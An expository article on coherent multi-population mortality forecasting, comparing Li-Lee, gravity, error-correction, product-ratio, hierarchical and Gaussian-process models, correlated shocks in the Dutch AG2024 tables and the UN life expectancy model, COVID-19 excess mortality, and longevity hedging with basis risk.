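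Shi and colleagues therefore require the expected values of the ratio and its square to stay finite as the forecast gets longer. Two random walks with identical drifts fail this test unless their shocks are also identical. Their central forecasts don't diverge, but the variance of the gap grows without limit, and so does the expected ratio.

For a model with one period index per population, Shi and colleagues prove that the populations' mortality rates won't drift apart if two conditions hold. At each age, β is the same in all populations, and the gap between any two indices is stationary, meaning it fluctuates around a fixed level with a stable variance. Econometricians call two series cointegrated if each behaves like a random walk but some combination of them, such as their difference, is stationary.

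### Other ways to link populations

The main alternatives to Li and Lee's model differ in what the populations share:

| Model | What populations share | What each population keeps | Is the forecast coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common age effects | Age pattern of change | Average death rates and period index | Only if the indices are cointegrated |
| Gravity | Trend of the larger population | A temporary gap from that trend | Yes, if the age pattern is also shared |
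| Error correction | Long-run relationships between indices | Speed of adjustment and yearly shocks | Yes, if every gap is stationary and the age pattern is shared |
| Product-ratio | Trend in the geometric mean | A stationary ratio to the mean | Yes |
| Hierarchical Bayesian | Distribution from which parameters come | Its own parameters | Depends on the restrictions, often only approximately |

Torsten Kleinow's common-age-effect model (2015) gives all populations the same age pattern β but lets each have its own index. Sharing β reduces the number of parameters, and estimated age patterns are often similar between countries at a similar level of development. The shared β does not stop the indices from drifting apart, so the forecaster has to restrict them separately.

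Kevin Dowd and colleagues introduced the gravity model in 2011 for a large population and a small related one. The large population's index moves independently of the small population's index, which is drawn towards it. Andrew Cairns and colleagues proposed a similar model in the same year, in which the dominant population's index is a random walk with drift and the gap between the two indices follows an AR(1) model. The yearly shocks to the dominant population's index and to the gap can be correlated.

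An error-correction model lets both populations adjust. For two populations, it can take this form:

change in κ_A = *c*_A − *p* × (κ_A − κ_B) + shock

change in κ_B = *c*_B + *q* × (κ_A − κ_B) + shock,

with last year's gap on the right-hand side. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that a fraction *p* + *q* of the gap disappears each year. If *q* is zero, only A adjusts, as in the gravity model. Different drifts no longer cause endless divergence, because the gap settles where the adjustment offsets them. If the log death rates in the example follow these equations and *p* and *q* are both 0.05, the difference of 0.5 points a year leads to a permanent gap of 0.5/0.1 = 5 percent.

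For the G7 countries, Shi and colleagues had to estimate 49 adjustment coefficients from annual data for 1956 to 2019. They used a Bayesian prior, a starting assumption that they then updated with the data. Under this prior, each country's index moves a tenth of the way towards the next listed country's index each year.

The results partly reflect that assumption. Japan came directly after the United States on the list, and the estimated strength of its pull on the American index was 0.0997, almost exactly the assumed 0.1. In the fitted model, shocks to Japanese mortality account for about 60 percent of the uncertainty in the American index after 50 years, but this is weak evidence that Japanese mortality actually influences American mortality.

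The product-ratio method, which Rob Hyndman and colleagues published in 2013, starts from the death rates themselves. For men and women, the forecaster calculates

*p* = √(*m*_men × *m*_women) and *r* = √(*m*_men / *m*_women).

If 2 percent of men and 1 percent of women die at some age in a year, *p* is 1.41 percent and *r* is 1.41. The forecaster lets *p* follow a trend but forecasts *r* with a stationary model, then calculates the men's rate as *p* × *r* and the women's as *p*/*r*. If *p* halves and *r* returns to a long-run level of 1.3, the forecast death rates are 0.92 percent for men and 0.54 percent for women.

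The method forecasts *p* and *r* separately, which is valid only if their errors are uncorrelated. The log of *p* is half the sum of the men's and women's log death rates, and the log of *r* is half their difference. The covariance between the two logs is therefore a quarter of the difference between the men's and women's variances, which is zero only if those variances are equal. Equal variances are a reasonable approximation for the two sexes, but less so for a large country and a small one with noisier death rates.

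In the hierarchical model by Shi and colleagues, each country has its own average death rate and β at each age, but the model pulls unusual estimates towards the rest, as in the earlier example of national rates of improvement. Because the βs still differ a little, the forecasts are only approximately coherent. Shi and colleagues accept this because a version with identical βs fitted the data much worse.

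### When coherence is a false assumption

Li and colleagues cite two studies as evidence of convergence. A 2001 study by Chris Wilson found that life expectancy became more similar around the world between 1950 and 2000, and a 2002 study by Kevin White found the same in 21 high-income countries between 1955 and 1996. Similar living standards and the spread of medical knowledge are reasons to expect this to continue.

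But some populations have moved apart for decades. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found in 2002 that the United States had been falling further behind the countries with the highest life expectancy. Shi and colleagues estimate that the American period index has been flat since 2010, while the indices of the other G7 countries continued to fall. Between 1972 and 2001, mortality at ages 60 to 89 improved faster for Americans in the top half of the earnings distribution than for those in the bottom half. Researchers have found similar patterns between social groups in Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Italy, and England and Wales.

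Sixty years of data is often too little to show whether two populations will stay together. If φ in the Li-Lee example is 0.97 instead of 0.9, deviations take about 23 years to halve instead of seven, and the 95 percent range for the ratio after 30 years widens from 0.91–1.09 to 0.86–1.16. With that much data, an estimate of 0.97 has a standard error of about 0.03, so it is hard to distinguish from 1, the value at which the deviation is a random walk and the gap can grow without limit.

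Forecasts from a fully coherent model can also depart too abruptly from recent trends. When Li and colleagues fitted the model by Cairns and colleagues to American and English men, the forecast gap began returning to its long-run level immediately and reached it in less than ten years, even though the two indices had been falling at quite different speeds since the 1990s, with no sign of convergence.

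This matters most to anyone whose money depends on the gap. In 2010, the reinsurer Swiss Re issued $50 million of bonds to protect itself against mortality improving much faster among older English and Welsh men than among middle-aged American men. Investors would begin to lose their principal if the difference in yearly improvement, measured over eight years, exceeded 3.4 percentage points, and would lose all of it at 3.9. A model that wrongly assumes coherence can understate the chance of such a loss.

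Li and colleagues also simulated a pension plan for English and Welsh men that hedges its risk with five contracts tied to American men's death rates. They used the Li-Lee model to set the size of each contract. The hedge removes 66 percent of the variance in the plan's costs if that model is right, but increases the variance by 27 percent if the two populations follow separate random walks.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of coherence alone, because the separate random walks also have independent shocks, and a contract unrelated to the plan's costs can only add risk. If the random walks were correlated, a well-chosen hedge could reduce the variance even without coherence. The share removed would be roughly the square of the correlation, or about a quarter if the correlation is 0.5.

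### Choosing the reference group

In a Li-Lee forecast, a country's long-run trend comes entirely from the group. If death rates fall by 1.5 percent a year in one plausible group and 2 percent in another, the country's forecast death rates 30 years ahead are about 14 percent lower with the second group. The choice of group can matter more than any detail of how the forecaster models the country's own deviations.

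The choice is especially difficult for poorer countries. Lyu (2018), in *Coherent Mortality Forecasting*, notes that their mortality has recently fallen very fast, mostly among the young, largely because of modernisation and better prevention of infectious disease. As chronic diseases become more important, improvement may slow and shift to older ages, as in rich countries. Forecasters can therefore borrow a rich group's trend, but it may fit the country's own past poorly.

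One response is to group countries using their mortality data. De Araújo and colleagues reviewed 27 papers that do this and found that clustering generally produced more accurate forecasts than single-country models did. Eastern and Western Europe repeatedly fell into separate groups, so a single European trend would probably be a poor choice. Some forecasters require coherence only within each group. Francesca Perla and Salvatore Scognamiglio do this with a neural network, arguing that coherence across many countries at once is too strong an assumption.

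Few of the reviewed papers checked how good their clusters were, and most used data from rich countries. The clusters are based on past similarity, and a country's mortality can later diverge from that of its group.

How populations are grouped may matter less for short forecasts. Miao, Li and Chen (2025), in *Gradient boosted multi-population mortality modelling with high-frequency data*, forecast weekly death rates in 30 countries with data from 2015 to 2019. They fit a Li-Lee model, fit another to its residuals, and repeat until little pattern remains. Accuracy differed only slightly across three ways of clustering the countries, and the method beat the benchmark models with all three. However, five years of weekly data mostly reflect seasonal variation and can't show which countries will share a trend for thirty years.

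### Weaker links between populations

Another response is to let populations diverge for a while. Li and colleagues call a forecast semicoherent if the gap can drift freely within a "tolerance corridor" but is pulled back when it leaves. They averaged the gap between the two period indices over five years, so that a single influenza epidemic would not trigger the change. These are the long-run yearly changes in each index that they estimated:

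| Position of the gap | England and Wales | United States |
|---|---|---|
| English index far below the American | −0.05 | −0.39 |
| Inside the corridor | −0.33 | −0.24 |
| English index far above the American | −0.69 | −0.55 |

Inside the corridor, English mortality falls faster and the gap between the two populations slowly widens. Once the English index is far enough below the American one, American mortality falls faster and the gap closes. This switch can happen at different times on different simulated paths, so the forecast includes long but not endless periods of divergence.

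The data provide limited support for this model. Its average error one year ahead was 4.12 percent of the death rate, compared with 4.13 percent for Li-Lee and 4.37 percent for random walks with a shared age pattern. Li and colleagues measured these errors on the same years they used to fit the models, and the errors are weak evidence about the gap decades ahead. The model also needs 30 coefficients for its three situations, plus the corridor's limits and the shock sizes, all estimated from 109 yearly changes in two countries.

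Credibility weighting is an older idea from insurance that reduces the influence of a small population's unreliable data. Lindholm and Pittarello (2026), in *Forecasting sub-population mortality using credibility theory*, assume that a reliable forecast exists for a large population and that a smaller group within it has death rates that are a fixed multiple of the large population's at each age. The forecaster estimates that multiple as a weighted average of 1 and the group's own ratio of observed to expected deaths. In the simplest case, the weight on the group's own ratio is

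expected deaths / (expected deaths + 1/τ²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true multiples between groups. Suppose τ is 0.1 and a group had 60 deaths when 50 were expected. Its own ratio is 1.2, with a weight of 50/(50 + 100) = one third, so the estimated multiple is 1.07. With 1,200 deaths and 1,000 expected, the weight rises to 0.91 and the estimate to 1.18.

This solves the problem of too little data but not that of false coherence, because the multiple stays the same in every future year. Earlier credibility models by Tsai and Yang (2015) and Tsai and Lin (2017) apply the weights to the part of the model that changes over time.

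Partial pooling of trends is one such compromise. If the forecaster puts a weight of 0.4 on each population's own drift and 0.6 on the average drift of A and B, the difference between their drifts falls from 0.5 to 0.2 points a year. B's death rate is then 6 percent higher than A's after 30 years, instead of 16 percent. The populations still diverge, but the forecast relies less on a difference that is hard to estimate from the data.

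### Accuracy of joint and separate models

Clark tested a model in which all countries follow one common path of mortality decline. The speed depends on how far along the path a country is and on the period. A country's departures from the usual age pattern fade slowly, with half-lives of 12 to 32 years. The test used 9,507 life expectancy outcomes from the Human Mortality Database, with forecasts up to 50 years ahead. The comparison included two models fitted to single countries, Lee-Carter and an extension by Hyndman and Shahid Ullah that smooths death rates across ages and uses several indices:

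| Model | Average absolute error (years) | Average of forecast minus outcome (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Lee-Carter | 3.82 | −3.21 |
| Hyndman-Ullah | 4.09 | −3.53 |
| Clark's common path | 4.10 | +1.06 |

The separate Lee-Carter models had the smallest absolute error, 7 percent below that of the common path. However, they were too pessimistic by more than three years on average, so most of their errors were in the same direction and wouldn't cancel when an insurer adds up its pensioners in many countries. The common path may therefore be the better choice for a total.

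The test also put the common path at a disadvantage, because Clark estimated it each time without data from the country being forecast, while the separate models used that country's own history. A forecaster with a long history for every country could estimate the path from all of them, which might make it more accurate.

Clark's reimplementation of the UN's life expectancy model had the smallest errors up to about 12 years ahead, but over the whole test its forecasts were 3.3 years too high on average. For death rates at single ages, the common path had an average error of 0.42 in the log death rate, compared with 1.14 for the UN-style method. Clark attributes the difference to the information that the UN method loses when it reduces all death rates to life expectancy and then reconstructs the rates from it.

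Requiring coherence seems to help more clearly when forecasting the two sexes. Lam and Wang fitted two joint models to Japanese data from 1947 to 1996 and forecast death rates at ages 0 to 100 in 2016. Both models used data from men and women together, but only one forced the difference between the sexes to be stationary. That model's typical error in the log death rate was 9 percent lower for men (0.182 versus 0.201) and 39 percent lower for women (0.146 versus 0.241).

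These figures are for one country in one year. In a comparison across ten developed countries, Lam and Wang's coherent model was also more accurate than the product-ratio method and separate models. *Coherent mortality forecasting by the weighted multilevel functional principal component approach* (2019) reports a similar result for a related model in nine developed countries. But joint forecasts don't necessarily improve both series. When Hyndman and colleagues introduced the product-ratio method, they found that it made forecasts much more accurate for men but slightly less accurate for women.

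The G7 study by Shi and colleagues gives less support to joint models. They compared models by marginal likelihood, a measure of fit closely related to accuracy one year ahead. The log marginal likelihood, where higher is better, was 54,890 for separate Lee-Carter models, 51,980 for the hierarchical model and 30,830 for a model with only a common trend. Part of the difference could arise because the separate models let the amount of random noise at each age vary by country, while the joint models used the same amounts for all seven countries. Shi and colleagues still prefer the hierarchical model because it keeps long-run forecasts together, and they report that it forecast later data well.

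A model can also improve the central forecast without improving the interval around it. In *Mortality and life expectancy forecasting for a group of populations* (2016), a joint model of several populations gave better central forecasts of men's life expectancy than Bayesian methods, but worse interval forecasts.

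## Correlated shocks in mortality forecasts and the accuracy of their intervals

Even if a model has the right common trend, death rates depart from it every year. A severe influenza winter raises mortality in several countries at once, in both sexes and at most older ages, and other setbacks last for years. If these departures are positively correlated, a simulation that draws them independently gets some ranges wrong:

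| Correlation between | Where a simulation includes it | Effect of setting it to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Joint draw of the yearly shocks to their period indices | Ranges for totals are too narrow, ranges for gaps too wide |
| Men and women | Joint draw of the shocks to their indices | The same, for example for total population and the gap in life expectancy |
| Ages | The period index, which moves all ages, and the residuals around it | Ranges for life expectancy and pension costs are too narrow |
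| Years | The persistence of each shock | Ranges for averages over several years are too narrow |

The correlation between the sexes alone can widen a forecast interval considerably. In the Italian forecast mentioned at the beginning, a correlation of 0.8 widened the interval for the 2050 population by 22 percent. If all the uncertainty came from mortality and migration, and equally from men and women, the increase would be 34 percent (√1.8 = 1.34). The actual increase was smaller, probably because fertility also contributes uncertainty, which the correlation doesn't affect.

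### The covariance matrix in the Dutch projection tables

Dutch pension funds use mortality tables that the Royal Dutch Actuarial Association updates every two years. The association's *Prognosetafel AG2024* (2024) uses a Li-Lee model with a common trend for fourteen Western European countries, including the Netherlands, and a temporary Dutch deviation from it. Men and women have separate European indices and Dutch deviations, so each year has four shocks. These follow a joint normal distribution with four variances and six covariances.

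The actuaries don't need this matrix for the central forecast, because they set all future shocks to zero. To simulate a path, a user draws four independent standard normal numbers for each year and multiplies them by a second matrix to give them the right variances and covariances. The European shocks then accumulate in a random walk, while the effects of the Dutch shocks fade in an AR(1) model.

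In this model, correlation between shocks affects even the forecast for Dutch men of one age in one year. Their log death rate is the sum of a European part and a Dutch part, so one year ahead

variance = European variance + Dutch variance + 2 × covariance.

Suppose the European shock has a standard deviation of 2 percent of the death rate, and the shock to the Dutch deviation from Europe has one of 1 percent. If Dutch mortality reacts less than Europe's to a shared influenza wave, the Dutch deviation falls when the European index rises. With a correlation of −0.5, the combined standard deviation is √(4 + 1 − 2) = 1.73 percent. Setting the correlation to zero gives 2.24 percent, so the interval for next year would be 29 percent too wide. If the Dutch deviation fades with φ = 0.9, the interval thirty years ahead would be only 9 percent too wide, because by then the accumulated European shocks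 account for most of the uncertainty.

Forecasters can therefore ignore correlation between countries when forecasting a single country, but only if they forecast it directly. If they build the forecast from several parts, they need the correlations between those parts.

The association estimated the matrix from 36 years of data on all four shocks and 13 earlier years of data on only the European ones. With 36 observations, an estimated correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.17. A similar matrix for forty countries and both sexes would contain 3,160 correlations.

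Dutch pension funds need the correlation between male and female mortality partly because many of them pay a pension to a member's surviving partner. If a woman dies earlier than expected, her husband's survivor's pension starts earlier, but if he also dies earlier, it ends earlier. The 2024 mortality table lowered life expectancy slightly for both sexes compared with the 2022 table, and more for women. For a 65-year-old woman, this reduced the reserve for her own pension by 0.2 percent but raised the reserve for her partner's future pension by 1.1 percent. The cost of a survivor's pension therefore depends largely on the gap between male and female mortality. If shocks to men and women are positively correlated, a simulation with independent shocks overstates the uncertainty in this cost.

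### Temporary and permanent shocks

The Dutch model represents the European index as a random walk, in which every shock is permanent. But if a bad influenza winter raises mortality for one year only, the index rises and then falls back, so consecutive yearly changes are negatively correlated. A random walk leaves out this correlation, which can make its long-range intervals much too wide.

Suppose permanent and temporary shocks to the death rate are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1 percent. Each yearly change then contains a permanent shock, this year's temporary shock and the disappearance of last year's, so its variance is 3. A random walk fitted to these changes gives a standard deviation of √(30 × 3) = 9.5 percent after thirty years. The true figure is 5.7 percent, because only the permanent shocks accumulate.

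The correlation between two countries also depends on which shocks they share:

| What the two countries share | Correlation between yearly changes | Correlation between errors after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Only the temporary shocks | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Only the permanent shocks | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The countries whose indices are more alike from year to year have almost unrelated long-run errors. If a forecaster models both indices as random walks with correlated shocks, the correlation between their errors is the same at every horizon, 0.67 in the upper row and 0.33 in the lower one. The forecaster would therefore get the long-run risk wrong in both rows. A fund that pays pensions for decades should estimate correlations from errors over several years where it can, even though it has fewer such errors.

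### Resampling past shocks

A forecaster can draw shocks at random from past shocks instead of from a normal distribution. This method, the bootstrap, keeps the shape of the past shocks' distribution, including occasional extreme years. But drawing each shock independently removes the correlations between them, so forecasters need a version of the bootstrap for dependent data.

D'Amato, Haberman and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Common Longevity Trends by a Multiple Population Approach*, developed one for the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Spain and Belgium, with data from 1950 to 2006. It works as follows:

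1. Fit a Lee-Carter model to each country and collect the five period indices.
2. Fit autoregressions to the yearly changes in the indices and to the residuals around the model. These capture the correlation over time and leave shocks that past values can't predict.
3. Draw from these shocks at random, with replacement.
4. Feed the drawn shocks through the autoregressions to get new residuals and new changes in the indices. Add up the changes and calculate new death rates.

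The residuals are far from independent. In Italy, the correlation between neighbouring ages ranged from 0.16 (ages 16 and 17) to 0.96 (ages 2 and 3), and it averaged 0.59 over ages 65 to 99. If the correlation falls by the same proportion with each extra year between ages, the average residual over those 35 ages has nearly twice the standard deviation it would have if the residuals were independent. For many ages, the residuals were also correlated over time. Some of this probably reflects slow changes in the age pattern of mortality, which a model with one index can't capture.

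Such strong correlations are a problem for the method. D'Amato and colleagues warn that it gives consistent results only if the correlation between series is weak. A simulation that took the shocks for all ages and countries from the same past year would preserve their same-time correlation, but the algorithm handles one series at a time.

They also averaged the simulated indices for each country and forecast each average with its own time series model. Their published intervals are therefore for one country at a time, and don't show how dependence between countries changes the range for a total across countries or a gap between them. They did not compare the intervals with later outcomes.

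### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process treats the log death rates for all ages, years and populations as one large joint normal distribution. In the version by Huynh and Ludkovski (2020), in *Multi-Output Gaussian Processes for Multi-Population Longevity Modeling*, the correlation between two underlying death rates is

*r* × exp[−(difference in age)² / 2*a*² − (difference in years)² / 2*b*²].

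Here *a* and *b* determine how quickly the correlation fades as the gaps in age and time grow, and *r* is the correlation between the two populations, which is 1 within the same population. For example, if *r* is 0.7 and *b* is 10 years, death rates at the same age in two countries, measured five years apart, have a correlation of 0.62. The model forecasts by calculating the joint distribution of future death rates across all ages, years and countries, given all the past rates.

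Eight countries have 28 values of *r*, one for each pair. Huynh and Ludkovski also tried a factor version, in which each country's death rates are a weighted sum of a few hidden surfaces that all countries share. With two surfaces, it needs only 16 weights. They tested both versions on one-year-ahead forecasts for Hungarians aged 70 to 84 in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The table gives the improvement over a model for Hungary alone, with two different groups of eight countries:

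| Model | Score of the whole distribution (CRPS) | Error of the central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Separate correlation for each pair, group 1 | 3% better | 3% worse |
| Two shared surfaces, group 1 | 17% better | 11% better |
| Separate correlation for each pair, group 2 | 2% worse | 25% worse |
| Two shared surfaces, group 2 | 14% better | 3% worse |

The simpler structure did better in both groups, as in the earlier fertility work that built correlations from a few characteristics. In the second group, it improved the forecast distribution without improving the central forecast. But three years of data for one country, Hungary, are weak evidence, and scores for a single country don't test the correlations in the joint forecast.

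Those correlations may also be unreliable because the model's average death rate depends on age and country but not on the year. The model therefore treats the decline since 1990 as a departure from the average. Death rates fell in most countries, so this shared decline raises the estimated *r*. If all countries have data for the same years and little random noise, the forecast errors also have a correlation of exactly *r*. The model then uses the same number for how similarly death rates declined and how similar the forecast errors will be, although these can be very different.

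The missing trend also makes the model unsuitable for long forecasts. Far beyond the last year of data, the forecast returns to the average level of the past, so death rates would rise again. The forecasts are coherent, because the gap between any two countries returns to a constant, but they are not plausible. The model is better suited to forecasts a few years ahead, especially when some countries publish their data before others.

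Huynh and Ludkovski mention two studies from 2015 that instead join the countries' period indices with copulas. The shortage of past extremes makes it hard to choose between copulas.

### Men and women in the UN's life expectancy model

Raftery, Lalic and Gerland (2014), in *Joint probabilistic projection of female and male life expectancy*, developed the UN's method of forecasting men's life expectancy from women's and the gap between the sexes, using data from 158 countries. For each five-year period, the gap is

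−0.268 + 0.953 × previous gap + 0.0056 × *F*₁₉₅₀ + 0.0056 × *F* − 0.085 × (years by which *F* exceeds 75) + shock,

where *F* is women's life expectancy in that period and *F*₁₉₅₀ is its value in 1950–1955. Once *F* exceeds 83 years, the gap follows a random walk without drift, because few countries had reached that level.

Any error in the forecast of women's life expectancy carries over to men's. When women's life expectancy is between 75 and 83 years, the error in men's is slightly larger. If women live one year longer than forecast in three consecutive periods, the gap between the sexes is about 0.2 years smaller than forecast by the third period, so men live about 1.2 years longer than forecast.

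In Laos, for example, the 80 percent interval for men's life expectancy in 2045–2050 runs from 73.9 to 89.4 years, a width of 15.5 years. The interval for the gap between the sexes is only 4.7 years wide even at the end of the century, from 0.3 to 5.0. Most of the uncertainty is about mortality in general, which affects both sexes.

Wars can change the gap suddenly. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, it rose from 5.3 years in 1985–1990 to 17.3 in 1990–1995, during the war, and then fell back to 5.4. Raftery and colleagues therefore drew the shocks from a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which produces many more extreme values than a normal distribution. Under this t distribution, an upward shock of at least twelve years has a probability of about 1 in 4,400 in each country and period. Under a normal distribution with the same 80 percent range, such a shock would practically never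 happen. Raftery and colleagues also restricted the gap to the range observed in the past, because the t distribution sometimes produced impossibly large values.

The model handles the size of such shocks better than their duration. Since 95 percent of the gap carries over to the next period, half of a shock would remain after about 70 years, whereas Bosnia's disappeared within one period. The model could reproduce that only with a second, equally rare shock in the opposite direction. Separating temporary shocks from lasting ones would solve this.

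### Coverage for one sex and for the gap

To test the method, Raftery and colleagues fitted it to data up to 1995 and forecast the next three five-year periods. They compared it with separate forecasts for men and women. The half-widths and errors are in years:

| Forecast | Inside 80% interval | Inside 95% interval | Average half-width of 80% interval | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
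| Men, separately | 79% | 94% | 2.05 | 1.44 |
| Men, from women and the gap | 76% | 93% | 1.90 | 1.32 |
| Gap, from separate forecasts | 80% | 92% | 1.57 | 0.78 |
| Gap, forecast directly | 73% | 94% | 0.76 | 0.66 |

For men alone, the two methods gave similar intervals. For the gap, the direct forecast's interval was only half as wide as the other method's. It was also somewhat too narrow, since coverage at the 80 percent level fell short by 7 percentage points. The test has 474 outcomes, but gaps persist over time, so the three periods for each country add little independent information. With 158 independent outcomes, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, less than half the shortfall.

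Correlation alone doesn't explain the narrower interval. The direct forecast's 95 percent interval had a half-width of 1.58 years and contained 94 percent of the gaps. The 80 percent interval from separate forecasts was equally wide on average but contained only 80 percent of them. The separate forecasts must therefore have had less accurate central values, or intervals that were too wide in some countries and too narrow in others.

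The width of 1.57 years is puzzling because the separate forecasts had half-widths of 1.61 years for women and 2.05 for men. If their errors were independent, the half-width for the gap would be about √(1.61² + 2.05²) = 2.6 years. The published figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66 between the errors, so the table probably understates how much wider fully independent forecasts would be.

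The same calculation for the joint method, with half-widths of 1.61 for women, 1.90 for men and 0.76 for the gap, implies a correlation of about 0.92 between the sexes. If that is right, treating the published male and female intervals as independent would also make the 80 percent interval for the average of the two sexes too narrow, and it would contain only about 65 percent of outcomes. The study doesn't test such averages, so it gives direct evidence about the gap but not about totals.

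### Errors shared between countries

The UN model is hierarchical, so it uses data from all countries to estimate each country's parameters, such as how fast life expectancy rises at a given level. But it draws the shocks to women's life expectancy independently for each country.

Raftery and colleagues found no evidence of correlated errors in 2013, and the UN still adds no correlation. The 2014 study can't settle the question because it tests only single countries. It also leaves out countries with a generalised HIV/AIDS epidemic, one of the clearest examples of a shock that affected many neighbouring countries at once.

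Even if the intervals for single countries had good coverage, the uncertainty of a regional average would depend heavily on how correlated the countries' errors are. In the test, the separate 95 percent intervals for women had an average half-width of 2.46 years. If twenty equal countries had intervals of that width, the half-width for their average would be 0.55 years with independent errors and 0.94 years with a correlation of 0.1. The UN's fertility model produced reasonable intervals for countries but intervals that were too narrow for regions. A comparable test of life expectancy would check regional averages over periods that include a major epidemic.

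### COVID-19 as a shared shock

COVID-19 raised mortality in most countries within two years, and forecasters had to decide how to treat those years of data. *Assessing the impact of the COVID-19 shock* (Robben, Antonio and Devriendt, 2021) stud"ied how a pandemic year affects the Li-Lee model, which is standard in Belgium and the Netherlands.

A simple example shows how much one year can matter. Suppose two countries' death rates have fallen by 2 percent a year for 59 years, with yearly shocks that have a standard deviation of 2 percent and a correlation of 0.1. In year 60, a pandemic adds 10 percent to both. If the forecaster includes that year and uses random walks, several estimates change:

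- The correlation between the countries' shocks rises from 0.1 to 0.36.
- The standard deviation of the shocks rises from 2 to 2.4 percent.
- The yearly decline falls from 2 to about 1.8 percent, which makes the forecast death rates thirty years ahead about 5 percent higher.
- The forecast also starts from a level that is 10 percent higher.

Including the pandemic year in the data gives a correlation that is wrong for both ordinary years, when it is still 0.1, and pandemics, when it is close to 1. Leaving that year out preserves the estimates for ordinary years but implies that no pandemic will happen again.

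In 2022 and 2024, the Dutch actuaries estimated the long-term trend and the covariance matrix from data up to 2019 and added a separate term for excess mortality above age 55. In the 2022 table, this term halved every year, but actual excess mortality fell more slowly. In 2023, deaths among women aged 55 to 90 were still 11 percent above the pre-pandemic forecast, while the excess among men had fallen from 10 percent in 2021 to 4 percent. In the 2024 table, they therefore reduced the term by only a quarter each year, so 24 percent of the excess would remain after five years, compared with 3 percent under the earlier assumption.

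The choice matters most for older pensioners, who have fewer years left for the excess to fade. Changing the tables reduced reserves for pensions already in payment by about 1 percent at age 85, but at most 0.2 percent at age 65.

*Prognosetafel AG2024* explains that four years of data were too few to estimate the rate of decline, so the rate was set by judgment. The excess follows the same course on every simulated path, so the simulations omit the uncertainty about it. The shocks are also very unlikely to produce another pandemic of this size, because they are based on data up to 2019. Users can add other scenarios, as the association suggests. For example, they could give each simulated year a small chance of a pandemic that raises mortality in all countries, and draw at random how quickly the increase fades.

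The association also tried to estimate the excess for Europe as a whole, but the results were unreliable because waves and countermeasures came at different times in different countries. If a wave peaks in December in one country and in January in another, the peaks fall in different calendar years, and part of the shared shock appears as lagged cross-correlation. A covariance matrix for shocks in the same year can't represent this lagged part.

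Drimble's *Bijgestelde levensverwachting levert gepensioneerden meer uitkering op* (2026) reports that the latest Dutch figures now treat part of the excess mortality since 2020 as permanent. *Structurele oversterfte NL verruimt pensioenbuffers* (van Loef, 2026) reports that life expectancy is still rising, but more slowly than forecasters had expected. If the permanent part is specific to the Netherlands, it is a lasting gap between Dutch and European mortality. A model in which the Dutch deviation fades back to its old level can't represent such a gap.

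### Hedging with a national index

A pension fund can protect itself with a contract that pays out when the national population lives longer than expected. The fund still bears basis risk, the risk that its own members' mortality differs from the national figures. D'Amato and colleagues cite a 2011 study of this risk by Johnny Li and Mary Hardy, who linked the two populations with a common-factor model.

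Consider a fund with 10,000 pensioners, of whom about 200 die each year. Chance alone gives the number of deaths a standard deviation of about 14, or 7 percent. National death rates follow a random walk with yearly shocks of 2 percent, and the fund's underlying death rate moves with them. Its members may also have shocks of their own, with a standard deviation of 1 percent a year. This is the share of the variance in the fund's death rate that the best possible hedge removes:

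| Members' mortality relative to the national level | One year ahead | Average over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 7% | 92% |
| Own shocks fade (φ = 0.9) | 7% | 86% |
| Own shocks accumulate | 7% | 75% |

Over one year, the hedge is almost useless, because chance accounts for nearly all of the variation. Over twenty years, chance mostly averages out, while the national shocks accumulate. A fund that judged the hedge by the correlation of only 0.27 between yearly death rates would wrongly reject it.

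The long-run result depends on whether the members' own shocks fade. Suppose the fund assumes that they do, with φ = 0.9, but they actually accumulate. The 95 percent interval for its members' average death rate over twenty years would still contain 93 percent of outcomes, so a test of that forecast would hardly reveal the mistake. But the hedged fund is exposed only to the gap between its members' mortality and the nation's, and its 95 percent interval for that gap would contain only 82 percent of outcomes.
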